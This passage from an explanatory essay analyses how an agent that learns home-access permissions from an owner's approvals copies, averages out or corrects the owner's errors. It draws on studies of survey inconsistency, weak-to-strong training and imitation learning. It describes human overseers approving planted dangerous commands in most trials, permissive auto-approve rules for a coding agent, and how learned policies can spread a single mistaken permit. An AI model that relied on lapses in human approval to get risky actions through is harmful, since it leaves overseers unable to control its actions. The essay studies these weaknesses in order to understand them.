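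Keswani and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent people are harder to predict. They trained a small neural network on some of each person's answers and tested it on others. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. Some of that gap is expected, because the researchers had sorted people partly by how much simple models of their answers changed between sessions. Predictions for the least steady group also tended to get worse as time passed after training. Some of these people may have been working out what they really thought, but the researchers could not tell from choices alone whether someone had thought a change through.

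People are much less likely to have reconsidered their answer when a survey repeats a question within minutes. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) reports results from 53 online surveys that did this. Most of the questions were choices between two options, such as political candidates with different attributes, and were repeated after a few other questions. On average, 23% of people gave a different answer the second time, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

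When the researchers clarified four questions from a national election survey, none of the changes significantly reduced the inconsistency. In other experiments, they told people which answer was better. In one, they said that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice for the person and the country, then asked for a vote in each of four contests. The best answer was A every time, yet 45% of people did not follow a fixed rule. The average across eight such experiments was about half. These results suggest that an owner can know the better answer and still sometimes give the other one, although people may take more care over a decision with real consequences than over a vote in an imaginary election.

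Survey answers also change over longer periods. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave 1,052 American adults a long questionnaire on politics, religion, family and other subjects, and repeated it two weeks later. The participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. They were also inconsistent in games played for real money, in which they decided, for instance, how much to give another player. Their second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

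The researchers used the first set of answers to test language models that imitated each participant. A model given a two-hour interview with the person and their other survey answers predicted 72.8% of the answers correctly. A model with further training on other participants' answers reached 75.2%. A model given only demographic facts such as age and race reached 60.4%, barely better than always choosing the most common answer in the sample. Three of the researchers founded a company that develops such simulations, but this has little bearing on how often participants gave the same answers again.

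### Why self-agreement limits an agent

If an owner answers the same question differently from one day to the next, no agent can match every answer. Suppose the owner approves the babysitter's four o'clock request with probability p, and nothing in the agent's record explains the exceptions. Two of the owner's answers agree if both are approvals or both are refusals, which happens with probability:

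p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose an owner choosing between two options picks the first with probability p, independently each time. Two of the owner's answers to the same question then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), the formula that Jenke and King use. The agent's best strategy is to always give the owner's more common answer, which matches the owner with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

If the owner gives their usual answer with probability p = 0.9, two of their answers to the same question agree 82% of the time, but an agent that always gives the usual answer can match the owner 90% of the time. The agent does better because a mismatch happens only when the owner departs from their usual answer, whereas either of two answers from the owner might be the unusual one. The formula also explains part of the difference between the survey and kidney results, because someone who departs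 from their usual answer 13% of the time will give two different answers to the same question about 23% of the time.

The largest share of people's decisions that an agent can match therefore depends on how their inconsistency is spread across questions, as well as how much there is. Suppose people give the same answer when asked again 77% of the time, as in the surveys by Jenke and King. If they are equally inconsistent on every question, the most common answer comes up about 87% of the time, and an agent could match that share. If they are instead perfectly consistent on 54% of questions and toss a coin on the other 46%, they still repeat their answers 77% of the time, but an agent could match only 77%. The kidney experiments suggest that people fall somewhere between these two patterns, since they were almost perfectly consistent on easy cases and varied on close ones.

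This matters when researchers divide a program's accuracy by the rate at which people agree with themselves. In the study by Park and colleagues, the best prompted model matched 72.8% of participants' answers, which is 92% of the 79.5% rate at which participants matched their own answers. The highest possible accuracy could be above 79.5%, so the model may have achieved less than 92% of what was possible.

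For a home access agent, the ceiling sets a minimum loss that training cannot reduce. If the ceiling for a certain kind of request is 77%, the loss will be at least 23%, and the agent will never meet the 15% threshold that Karimi and colleagues suggest. Most household requests are probably easier than choosing between two patients, so the ceiling over a whole log should be much higher. Recording more about each case, such as whether a dangerous dog is loose, can also raise the ceiling.

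The ceiling limits only how often an agent can match its owner, which is different from how often it can be right. For example, an agent that approved every planted command would match Anthropic's testers 86.4% of the time.

The table collects the main error rates. They come from different tasks and use different standards, so they do not form a ranking.

| Study | Kind of fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|
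| Wu and colleagues | Wrong permit: sharing unnecessary data presented as necessary | 78.2% of occasions |
| Wu and colleagues | Wrong denial: withholding a social security number the task needed | About 46% of occasions |
| Anthropic | Wrong permit: approving a planted dangerous command | 86.4% of testers |
| Yan | Wrong permit: letting through actions beyond the task when judging each one | Roughly 40% of such actions |
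| Boerstler and colleagues | Inconsistent: departing from one's usual answer | 12–14% on close cases, at most 1% on easy ones |
| Keswani and colleagues | Inconsistent: changing an answer to a repeated case | 6–20%, depending on the case |
| Jenke and King | Inconsistent: two different answers within one survey | 23% of people |
| Park and colleagues | Inconsistent: a different answer after two weeks | 20.5% of answers |

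## Do inconsistent decisions average out?

Occasional mistakes average out if the agent settles on one answer for each kind of case. If all decisions are weighted equally, the agent learns whichever one the owner makes more often, so it doesn't repeat any error the owner makes less than half the time. The agent can then be more reliable than the owner.

Suppose the owner keeps power tools in a shed and does not want the babysitter to go in. When the babysitter asks to open it, the owner refuses 90% of the time and otherwise approves without noticing which door the request is for. These approvals are wrong by the owner's own considered judgement, so the owner's error rate is 10%. Permitting earns the agent 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average and denying earns 0.8. Once the agent has learned this, it correctly refuses every time. Its loss is still 10%, so anyone who looked only at the loss would mistake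 the owner's errors for the agent's.

An agent that copies the owner's frequencies would permit one shed request in ten, at random, keeping the 10% error rate. It would also match the owner less often than an agent that always refuses, because it would rarely permit a request on the same day the owner did. Language models can work either way. A model trained on people's writing learns how likely each continuation is, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Lowering a setting called the *temperature* makes the program choose the most likely continuation more often, until it almost always does.

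Exploration also causes some errors. An epsilon-greedy agent that picks at random in 5% of cases will open the shed for 2.5% of requests, however well it has learned what the owner wants.

Weighting the two kinds of error unequally moves the cut-off. With a penalty of 5 for a wrong permit, the agent permits only what the owner permits more than 75% of the time. It therefore avoids copying wrong permits even if the owner makes them 70% of the time, but it avoids copying wrong denials only if the owner makes them less than 25% of the time. If the owner wrongly refused the grandmother on three afternoons in ten, this agent would learn to always refuse her.

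### How many decisions the agent needs

In a small sample, the more common decision can be the wrong one by chance. If the owner's error rate is e, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of decisions, n, that keeps the probability of a wrong majority at or below d:

n = ln(1/d) / (2(0.5 − e)²)

For a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives these numbers:

| Owner's error rate | Decisions that suffice |
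|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 17 |
| 30% | 38 |
| 40% | 150 |
| 45% | 600 |

Halving the distance between the error rate and 50% quadruples the number of decisions needed. The formula often overestimates this number. At an error rate of 10%, the majority of three decisions is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and at 40%, about 65 decisions are enough.

These numbers are for a single kind of case, and a household has many. The functions and kinds of person in the study by He and colleagues make 132 combinations, without counting the time of day. At an error rate of 10%, the agent would need about 25 decisions on each combination, or 3,300 in all, to keep the chance of even one wrong majority below 5%. Some cases are also rare. If the babysitter asks about the shed once a month, ten decisions take ten months. An agent can learn faster by pooling similar cases, but it may then pool cases that the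 owner had good reason to treat differently.

### When the errors don't cancel

The calculation assumes that errors in different decisions are independent. Suppose the owner reviews the log once a week and is careless in one week out of ten, marking every shed request wrongly. The error rate is still 10%, but all the marks from a careless week are wrong, however many there are. The agent needs marks from ten different weeks to get the protection that the formula gives for ten decisions. Errors may well cluster like this in practice, since Anthropic's testers missed the planted command more often late in a session.

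The agent must also be able to tell different cases apart. Suppose the dangerous dog is loose on one afternoon in five, and the owner correctly refuses to let the children out on those days only. An agent that does not record whether the dog is loose learns to always let them out, so it is wrong on one afternoon in five, although its owner was never wrong. Averaging discards the owner's correct refusals, and more data would only make the agent more confident in its answer.

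Lastly, the owner must be right more often than wrong. If not, the majority is the error, and the agent learns it.

### Weighing approvals against disapprovals

An agent that knows roughly how reliable its teacher is can also work out how far to trust a majority. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat a teacher's "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is correct, where most earlier methods turned it into a reward. Let C be the *consistency* of the teacher, meaning the probability that a label is correct, and let k be the number of approvals of an action minus the number of disapprovals. The probability that the action is right is then:

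C^k / (C^k + (1 − C)^k)

The formula starts from even odds that the action is right. An approval is C/(1 − C) times as likely if the action is right as if it is wrong, so each approval multiplies the odds by that amount and each disapproval divides them by it. When C is 0.8, the multiplier is 4, and two more approvals than disapprovals give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. When C is 0.55, the multiplier is only 1.22, and reaching the same probability takes 14 more approvals than disapprovals. When C is 0.5, the labels carry no information and the formula always gives a probability of 0.5.

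This can lead to a different decision from the one an agreement reward teaches. In the household with a threshold of 0.75, the agent refuses the babysitter's afternoon requests although the owner permits seven in ten. If C is 0.8, seven approvals and three disapprovals give k = 4 and a probability of 0.996 that permitting is right, so an agent that applied the same threshold to this probability would permit the requests. It would be treating the three disapprovals as slips, which would be a mistake if the owner disapproved because the dog was loose on those days.

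The formula depends on k alone, so twelve approvals and ten disapprovals also give 0.94. A teacher who is right 80% of the time would very rarely produce such an even split, so it should cast doubt on the value of C. But Griffith and colleagues treat C as known and fixed. They also assume that the teacher knows the right answer and that all errors come from noise in communicating it.

Tests of the method, called Advise, used a simulated teacher in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. The agent learned from both the teacher's labels and the games' points. When the teacher labelled every action but was right only 55% of the time, Advise improved on learning without a teacher by 0.21 of the maximum possible score in Pac-Man and 0.16 in Frogger. Turning the same labels into rewards gave improvements of 0.14 and 0.03. When the teacher was right 80% of the time and labelled half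 the actions, Advise did better than the reward method in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) and slightly worse in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17).

The agent did not need to know C exactly. When the true value was 0.8, assuming 0.55 wasted nearly all of the feedback, while assuming 1.0 made learning faster. Griffith and colleagues therefore recommend the closest overestimate, though they warn that overestimating can leave the agent with a poor policy when feedback is rare. The games' points can eventually correct a false belief, but a lock agent has no such second source of information. If it assumed C was 1, a single careless approval would make it certain that the approved action was right.

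### Acting on advice at once

Averaging protects an agent only if it waits for several opinions. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, simulated a robot that wipes a table and has to move a cup out of the way. The robot earned 1 for finishing, lost 1 for a mistake that ended the attempt (such as reaching for the cup while holding the sponge), and lost 0.01 for every other step. A second program, which had already learned the task, sometimes told the robot what to do next. The researchers varied how consistent this teacher was and the robot's *obedience*, the share of the advice it followed.

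When the learner got advice a quarter of the time, a teacher with a consistency of 0.75 or 0.8 hardly helped. With a teacher at 0.95, the learner did nearly as well as with a perfect one. A rough calculation suggests why the difference was so large. The shorter route through the task has 23 states, so the learner would get about six pieces of advice along it. The chance that at least one is wrong is 74% at a consistency of 0.8 and 26% at 0.95, and one wrong move can end the attempt.

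Giving advice more often did not make up for its poor quality. At a consistency of 0.75, more frequent advice slightly lowered the rewards. When the advice was poor, learners that followed only a quarter of it did much better than those that followed all of it. Ignoring advice helped because it let them rely more on the task's own rewards, even though they ignored it at random and so did not separate good advice from bad. With a perfect teacher, even learners that followed a quarter of the advice did far better than learners without a teacher.

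Advise improved with labels that were barely more accurate than chance, while this robot hardly improved with advice that was right 80% of the time. The tasks were different, but the two systems also used feedback differently. Advise kept a tally of the labels for each action, whereas the robot carried out each suggestion before it could get a second opinion.

Cruz and colleagues also found that the program that earned the most reward gave worse advice than one with more even experience of the whole task. The higher-earning program had specialised in the shorter route and had rarely or never visited some states, so it could not advise on what to do there. Similarly, an owner may be very reliable about the babysitter, who comes every week, but unreliable about a plumber who comes once a year, and a single value of C would hide that difference.

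Errors do even more damage over a long chain of decisions when the agent learns only from recordings. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a learner that tries to match an expert but can observe only a noisy version of it, which has a probability η of acting on noise at each step. If the task has H steps, the number of recordings the learner needs can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2). For η = 0.1, this multiplier is about 3.5 for ten steps and 46,000 for a hundred. The learner avoids this growth if it tries the task itself and asks the noisy expert what it would have done at each point. If the noise-free expert always gives the same answer in the same situation, the multiplier is then (1 − η)^−2, or 1.23 for η = 0.1, however long the task.

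In one experiment, small language models learned to add 31 numbers step by step from a teacher that had a 20% chance of going wrong at each step and wrote nonsense after its first error. The new method reached perfect accuracy. Training on recordings of the teacher failed completely, even with more than a million examples, and so did existing methods of questioning the teacher. The main difference between the new method and those earlier questioning methods was that the student always took the step it gave the highest probability.

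Sriraman and colleagues also give a condition for learning when the noise distribution is unknown. If the noise never puts a probability above ρ on any single action, η(1 + ρ) must be less than 1. With only two answers and noise that always picks the wrong one, ρ is 1, so η must be below 0.5, the same limit as for a simple majority. These results favor a home access agent, because it gets marks on its own decisions and can treat each request as a separate one-step task.

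### Models that beat the judge they copy

Decades earlier, psychologists had seen models of people's judgements outperform the people themselves. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. Each psychologist had rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. Goldberg fitted a *linear model* to each psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. A linear model multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results.

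The models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.31 with the true diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists' predictions, and 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate.

The model helps because it always gives the same answer to the same scores, but it also discards any good judgement that the formula cannot express. Goldberg writes the two effects as an equation:

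gain = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

G is the correlation between the judge's model and the best linear model of the truth. Rₑ measures how well a linear model can predict the truth, and Rₛ how well one can predict the judge. C measures how closely the judge's departures from the formula track the truth, not how consistent a teacher is. On average, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. These values make the first term about 0.07 and the second about 0.05, so the models lost most of what they had gained.

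Removing inconsistency raised the typical psychologist's correlation with the diagnoses from 0.28 to 0.31, only a sixth of the way to the 0.46 achieved by the best linear formula for these patients. Most of the shortfall came from psychologists giving the scores the wrong weights, which the models copied.

Averaging over people worked better. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35, and a model of that mean did slightly worse, at 0.33. This supports the idea that models outperform people by removing noise, since the group average had already removed most of it.

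Robyn Dawes found a similar effect in a 1971 study of admissions to a graduate programme in psychology at the University of Oregon. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the admissions committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students. That figure comes from only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale. The correlation for a model of the committee was 0.06 higher, according to figures collected in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016).

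But Dawes also reports that giving equal weight to an applicant's test score, grades and undergraduate college produced a correlation of 0.48. Dawes had already argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that even linear models with random weights were better than real judges. If almost any sensible formula beats the judge, part of a model's advantage comes from using a formula at all, and its success is weak evidence that it has captured the judge's underlying policy.

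Dawes knew of only one published study in which models of people's judgements failed to beat the people themselves. In that study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%. Some of the financial ratios had extreme values, and after Goldberg rescaled the ratios, 72% of the models beat their officers. The officers' judgements had not changed, so a model's success can depend on how it represents each case.

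Kaufmann and Wittmann combined 35 studies and found that models beat both expert and novice judges on average. The change in correlation ranged from a loss of 0.19, when students estimated people's intelligence from inkblot tests, to a gain of 0.73 on a task about attitudes. These models required a judge who was right to some degree and measurements that each always counted in the same direction, such as higher grades always counting in an applicant's favour. Household permissions often don't meet the second condition. An owner might let a neighbour in only when a parent is home and let the babysitter in only when both parents are out, and no sum of fixed weights for the person and the parents' whereabouts can express both rules.

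### From chess players to crowds of experts

The same effect appeared in language models. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models to predict the next move in records of online chess games. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. With a temperature near zero, the first two models played at a rating of around 1500, well above any player they had learned from.

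Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that reproduces how often the players choose each move cannot outscore the best player, because its expected score is the average of theirs. Choosing the most likely move instead works like a vote. Their result closest to the case of an owner concerns a single expert who usually acts correctly but sometimes picks at random. They prove that a model of this expert will do better than the expert if the temperature is low enough.

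The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. A weak player may choose reasonable moves for most of a game and then make one blunder. If players blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders.

The third model's rating did not rise above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who does the same. The stronger players' moves did vary less, although the researchers could measure this only in common positions. Most positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once, so the model must also have learned to treat similar positions alike. A household agent that pools similar requests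 relies on the same ability.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the role of varied errors using simulated experts, who each believed a mixture of true and false claims about a fictional world of people and places. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts, each right about 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

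A vote among experts who are each wrong 80% of the time can still pick the right answer, because their errors scatter over many false answers and leave the truth as the most common one. An owner who can only permit or deny has only one way to be wrong, so errors cannot scatter and the 50% limit applies. Abreu and colleagues also point out that real people often share misconceptions, which a vote preserves. Their models could still beat every expert if people wrote mostly about what they knew. In the house, the parent who hired the babysitter would mark the babysitter's requests and the other parent would mark the plumber's.

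Another approach is to estimate how good each teacher is. In *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a model scores demonstrations from several people of unknown skill, and an agent then learns from both the demonstrations and the scores. In the hardest test, the demonstrators acted correctly only 5% to 15% of the time, but the method still beat every rival that did not receive extra information about the truth. Its skill estimates in that test were off by 0.03 to 0.13, a large error when the true values average 0.1, so the method evidently did not need accurate estimates. However, it relied on having several demonstrators of differing skill, and an agent with one owner can only compare that owner's decisions with one another.

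## What happens when the owner keeps making the same mistake?

An agent rewarded for agreement learns the decision the owner makes most often in each kind of case. This filters out occasional mistakes, but if the owner makes the same mistake in more than half of the cases of one kind, the agent learns to make it every time. Suppose the owner has said that the grandmother may come in, but marks the unlocking as wrong on six evenings out of ten. With equal weights, permitting earns the agent 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average and denying earns 0.2, so the agent refuses her every evening. Its error rate for these requests is 100%, compared with the owner's 60%.

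An agent can do this and still make fewer mistakes overall than its owner. Suppose a household has ten equally common kinds of request, and the owner errs 10% of the time on nine of them and 60% of the time on the tenth. The owner is then wrong on 15% of all requests. The agent is always right about the nine kinds and always wrong about the tenth, so it is wrong on 10%. Its loss is 13%, which meets the 15% threshold that Karimi and colleagues suggest. No one could tell from that figure that the agent never lets the grandmother in.

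### Approving dangerous commands

Anthropic's testers approved planted dangerous commands with probability p = 0.864. Suppose an agent that could recognise such commands learned from the testers' decisions, with a reward of +1 for agreeing and −1 for disagreeing. Approving would earn 0.73 on average and refusing −0.73, so the agent would learn to approve every dangerous command, even though the testers stopped about one in seven.

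A larger penalty for wrong permits can reverse this. If the other three weights stay at 1, the threshold formula puts the penalty, c, at which the agent starts to refuse at:

c = (3p − 1) / (1 − p)

For p = 0.864, this is 11.7, so the penalty for a wrong permit has to be about 12 times the weight of any other outcome. But a penalty of 12 raises the threshold to 13/15, or about 87%, for every kind of request. The agent would then also refuse any safe request that owners approve less often than 87% of the time. If a developer turned down one in five harmless requests to install a package, perhaps because they preferred a different one, the agent would refuse all of them.

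The right penalty also depends on how tired the owner is. It would be about 9 at the testers' early block rate of about 17%, but 37 at their late-session rate of about 5%. With a penalty of 37, the agent would refuse anything that owners approve less than 95% of the time.

This is only a calculation; Anthropic did not train an agent on the testers' answers. It also treats the testers as a single owner. Each tester saw just one planted command, so we can't tell whether everyone misses such commands most of the time, or one person in seven always catches them and the rest never do. In the second case, an agent with a careful owner would learn to refuse the commands, but an agent with any other owner would approve them however large the penalty, because its owner would never give it an example of a refusal.

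### How one mistake spreads

A single decision can also decide many cases the owner has never looked at. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything.

The home access system can generalise in a similar way without the owner writing a rule. Karimi and colleagues call this step *planning*. A designer ranks some of the attribute values, for instance by placing "teenager" above "minor". Two cases are neighbours if they differ in only one attribute and the ranking connects the two values. The algorithm copies each permit in the log to its higher-ranked neighbours and each denial to its lower-ranked neighbours, unless those neighbours are already in the log. For example, it extends a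 minor's permit to a teenager and a teenager's denial to a minor.

Suppose the parents don't want either of their children to order goods online. One evening the younger child asks to place an order from the living room. The agent permits it, and the owner skims the log and marks the decision as right. The mistaken permit then travels as follows:

1. The log gains an entry that permits a minor to order online from the living room in the evening.
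2. The algorithm looks up the case that differs only in age, and finds that no teenager has yet made this request.
3. It adds an entry that permits a teenager to do the same.

The teenager now has a permission that the owner never considered, and correcting the original mistake does not remove it. If the owner refuses the younger child's next order, the algorithm copies that denial only to people ranked below "minor", so the teenager's permit stays in the log. The owner can counter that permit only by judging a request from the teenager.

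If three attributes of a case each have one higher-ranked value, the algorithm makes three copies of the permit. Karimi and colleagues say the algorithm copies only to immediate neighbours, but their pseudocode adds the copies to the log it is working through and doesn't specify whether it then copies those too. If it does, a mistaken permit reaches all seven higher-ranked combinations.

Averaging can't reduce the error in a copied answer, because the answer comes from a single decision. If the two neighbouring cases have the same correct answer, the copy is wrong as often as the owner is.

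Planning helps when the owner is right. It reduced the loss by 25% on the third set of handwritten rules and by at least 10% on every log where Karimi and colleagues tried it. But the simulated owners never made mistakes, so the tests didn't measure the harm from copying wrong decisions.

### Why more decisions do not help

When an owner is wrong about some request more often than not, more feedback makes an agent more likely to adopt the error. If the owner is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three decisions is right 35% of the time, the majority of 11 is right 25%, and the majority of 101 only about 2%.

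Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to calculate how much feedback a learner needs when a person's answers are biased in some cases. The learner meets cases at random and may ask up to n times which of two actions the person prefers. In a fraction α of the cases, the feedback is biased. Elsewhere it is a coin toss. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which action is better in the biased cases, and the learner does not know which world it is in. In one world, the person prefers the better action with probability ½ + ε, and in the other with probability ½ − ε. Choosing as if in the wrong world costs γ on average. Gaikwad's bound states that, in at least one of the worlds, any learner falls short of the best possible result by at least:

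(γ/4) · exp(−n·α·κ), where κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε)

Here κ measures how much one answer about a biased case reveals. If 5% of cases are biased and ε is 0.1, κ is about 0.08. The bound is then 0.17γ after 100 questions and 0.004γ after 1,000. The guaranteed gap shrinks towards zero as the owner answers more questions, so the bound, taken at face value, does not support the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*.

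The proof has a flaw, however, and correcting it makes the situation worse for the learner. Suppose that in one world the grandmother should be let in, and the owner approves 60% of the time. In another world she should be kept out, but the owner still approves 60% of the time. These owners choose the better action with probabilities of ½ + 0.1 and ½ − 0.1, as Gaikwad specifies, yet they produce the same log, so the learner cannot work out which world it is in, however many answers it sees. The proof misses this because it treats each answer as if the learner could see whether it favoured the better action, which is what the learner is trying to find out.

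Gaikwad also considers a learner that knows which cases are biased. It asks only about those and follows the majority. According to the paper, the shortfall drops to at most η after about this many cases:

ln(γ/η) / (2αε²)

In the same example, reducing the shortfall to 1% of γ would require waiting for about 4,600 cases and asking the owner about the 230 biased ones. The same objection applies, because 230 answers would show what the owner usually prefers but not whether the owner is right.

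An agent that knows where its owner is unreliable can still stop trusting those marks and look for evidence elsewhere. To correct the marks from the log alone, it would also have to know which way the owner errs. In Griffith and colleagues' formula for weighing approvals, an approval counts against an action if the teacher is right less than half the time. An agent that knew its owner was usually wrong about evening visits could therefore do the opposite of what the owner preferred.

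### Copied bias in practice

A program built to agree with an institution's staff can reproduce their bias. In 1988, Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that St George's Hospital Medical School in London had discriminated against women and applicants from ethnic minorities. The school used a computer program to decide whom to interview. A staff member had written it in the 1970s after studying how the selectors chose, and had adjusted it until its gradings reportedly agreed with theirs 90–95% of the time. The program marked down women and people whose names and birthplaces suggested they were not white, much as the selectors had done. As many as 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of it.

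Although a person tuned that program by hand and a bandit adjusts itself, the target in both cases is to match human decisions. The program met that target, but its high agreement with the selectors was no evidence that it was fair.

Models that learn from labelled examples can pick up the labeller's habits. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, a 2026 paper on finding names in text, examines a model trained on labels written by another language model. When the trained model missed a name in new text, the labelling model had also made an error there 79% of the time. The figure was 81% for names it marked only in part, but 55% for names it put in the wrong category. The trained model had not seen the labeller's answers for this text, so it had probably learned some of the labeller's habits, though some of the overlap may just reflect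 passages that were hard for both models.

### When a stronger student copies its teacher

An agent that knows more than its owner could in principle recognise the owner's errors. Researchers study this possibility through *weak-to-strong* training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained small models on correct answers, then trained larger models on the small models' labels for new examples. They measured how much of the gap each larger model closed between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy the larger model would have reached with correct labels. A score of 0 means the larger model did no better than the small one, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

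When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4, the student typically closed about half of the gap on language tasks. Students usually closed only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to learning an owner's judgements.

The students beat their teachers even though they were trained to match the teachers' labels. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, such training should lead to perfect imitation and no gain. On the preference task, students much larger than their teachers often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen every training example once, apparently because they had begun to learn the teachers' mistakes. Yet larger students agreed with those mistakes less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them.

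A simpler experiment, with science questions, suggests that the type of error matters most. The teacher was a basic classifier that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce all of its mistakes. A student trained on the teacher's labels was barely more accurate than the teacher. The researchers then took correct labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match the teacher's error rate. A student trained on these became much more accurate than its labels. When the researchers added random flips to the teacher's own labels, the student roughly matched the teacher's original accuracy. It removed the random errors but kept the teacher's bias, much as Goldberg's models of psychologists had done.

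A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a student will learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) finds that a student learning from several weak teachers inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. The best teacher for one student can be the wrong choice for another, and weighting teachers by their raw errors can make a student perform far worse than it could have.

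The same effect can occur in the home. Suppose the owner always admits the grandmother in the daytime and always refuses her in the evening, and a quarter of her visits are in the evening. An agent that records the hour learns to refuse her in the evening. An agent that doesn't record it sees only that the owner admits her 75% of the time, so with equal weights it always lets her in, which is correct. Recording more about each case usually helps, as with the loose dog, but it also lets the agent learn a bias more exactly.

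What the student has already learned also matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student that is 60% accurate can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is 70% accurate. Its explanation is that the two models have learned different things, so the student can combine the teacher's knowledge with its own. The student has less to add if both models have the same gaps in their knowledge.

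Even a better-informed student may fail if its cases differ from the ones its teacher learned from. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model of this problem, using the example of telling cows from camels in photographs. Most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, so a weak teacher may confuse the animal with its background. In the model, if unusual photographs are as common in the teacher's training data as in the student's, the student always beats the teacher once it has enough labels. If the proportions differ, the student can fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows. Experiments on image classification supported the theory. An owner who formed their habits when a babysitter came only in the daytime may be a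 similarly poor teacher once most requests come in the evening.

Liu and colleagues could improve the student by training it again on the examples where it was most confident. *Trust Functions* (2026) gives a similar summary of the wider theory, in which students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data makes them correctable.

### What prior knowledge can correct

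The most successful methods encourage the student to rely on what it has already learned. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap closed on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. The term did not always help, and it sometimes made results worse when teacher and student were close in ability.

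More recent methods have come close to eliminating the gap on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to a team of nine AI agents. The task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, with a model of half a billion parameters teaching one of four billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents found a method that closed 97% in five days.

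Another of the agents' methods, which closed 78% of the gap, shows how such a correction can work. It estimates how the teacher's error rate varies with features of each example, such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student agrees. It then combines the teacher's label with the student's initial prediction, giving the prediction more weight where the teacher seems unreliable. A home access agent would need a similar independent prediction to overrule an owner who is usually wrong.

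These results probably overstate what an agent could do without access to correct answers. The AI agents never trained on the correct labels for this task, but they could submit predictions for scoring any number of times, and they used the scores to choose their methods. An owner's agent would have no such scores. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried the 78% method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, in Anthropic's production system, it produced no clear improvement. The model's initial predictions were too weak to correct the labels, although the researchers suspect that a better way of eliciting them would have helped.

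A student may even do better without human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a language model label examples itself. Their method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. One test asked which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people labelled the posts with perfect consistency but were right only 60% of the time on the test examples. The model's own labels led to an accuracy of 80%, as good as training on the correct answers. Using the human labels as examples gave worse results. Averaging cannot remove errors this consistent, but the model could avoid them by drawing on its earlier training.

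The method failed when the right answer depended on a private preference. Wen, Ankner and colleagues imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance because it could not infer this person's taste from its general knowledge of poetry.

Prior knowledge can also include the mistakes that people commonly make. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods of this kind on data in which something other than the truth stood out, such as what people believe or a text's political leaning. All the existing methods did significantly worse on this data than on ordinary data, and combining several predictors helped only sometimes. Burns and colleagues had raised the related concern that future models may represent human behaviour so well that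 people's errors will be easier for them to copy than small models' errors are for today's models.

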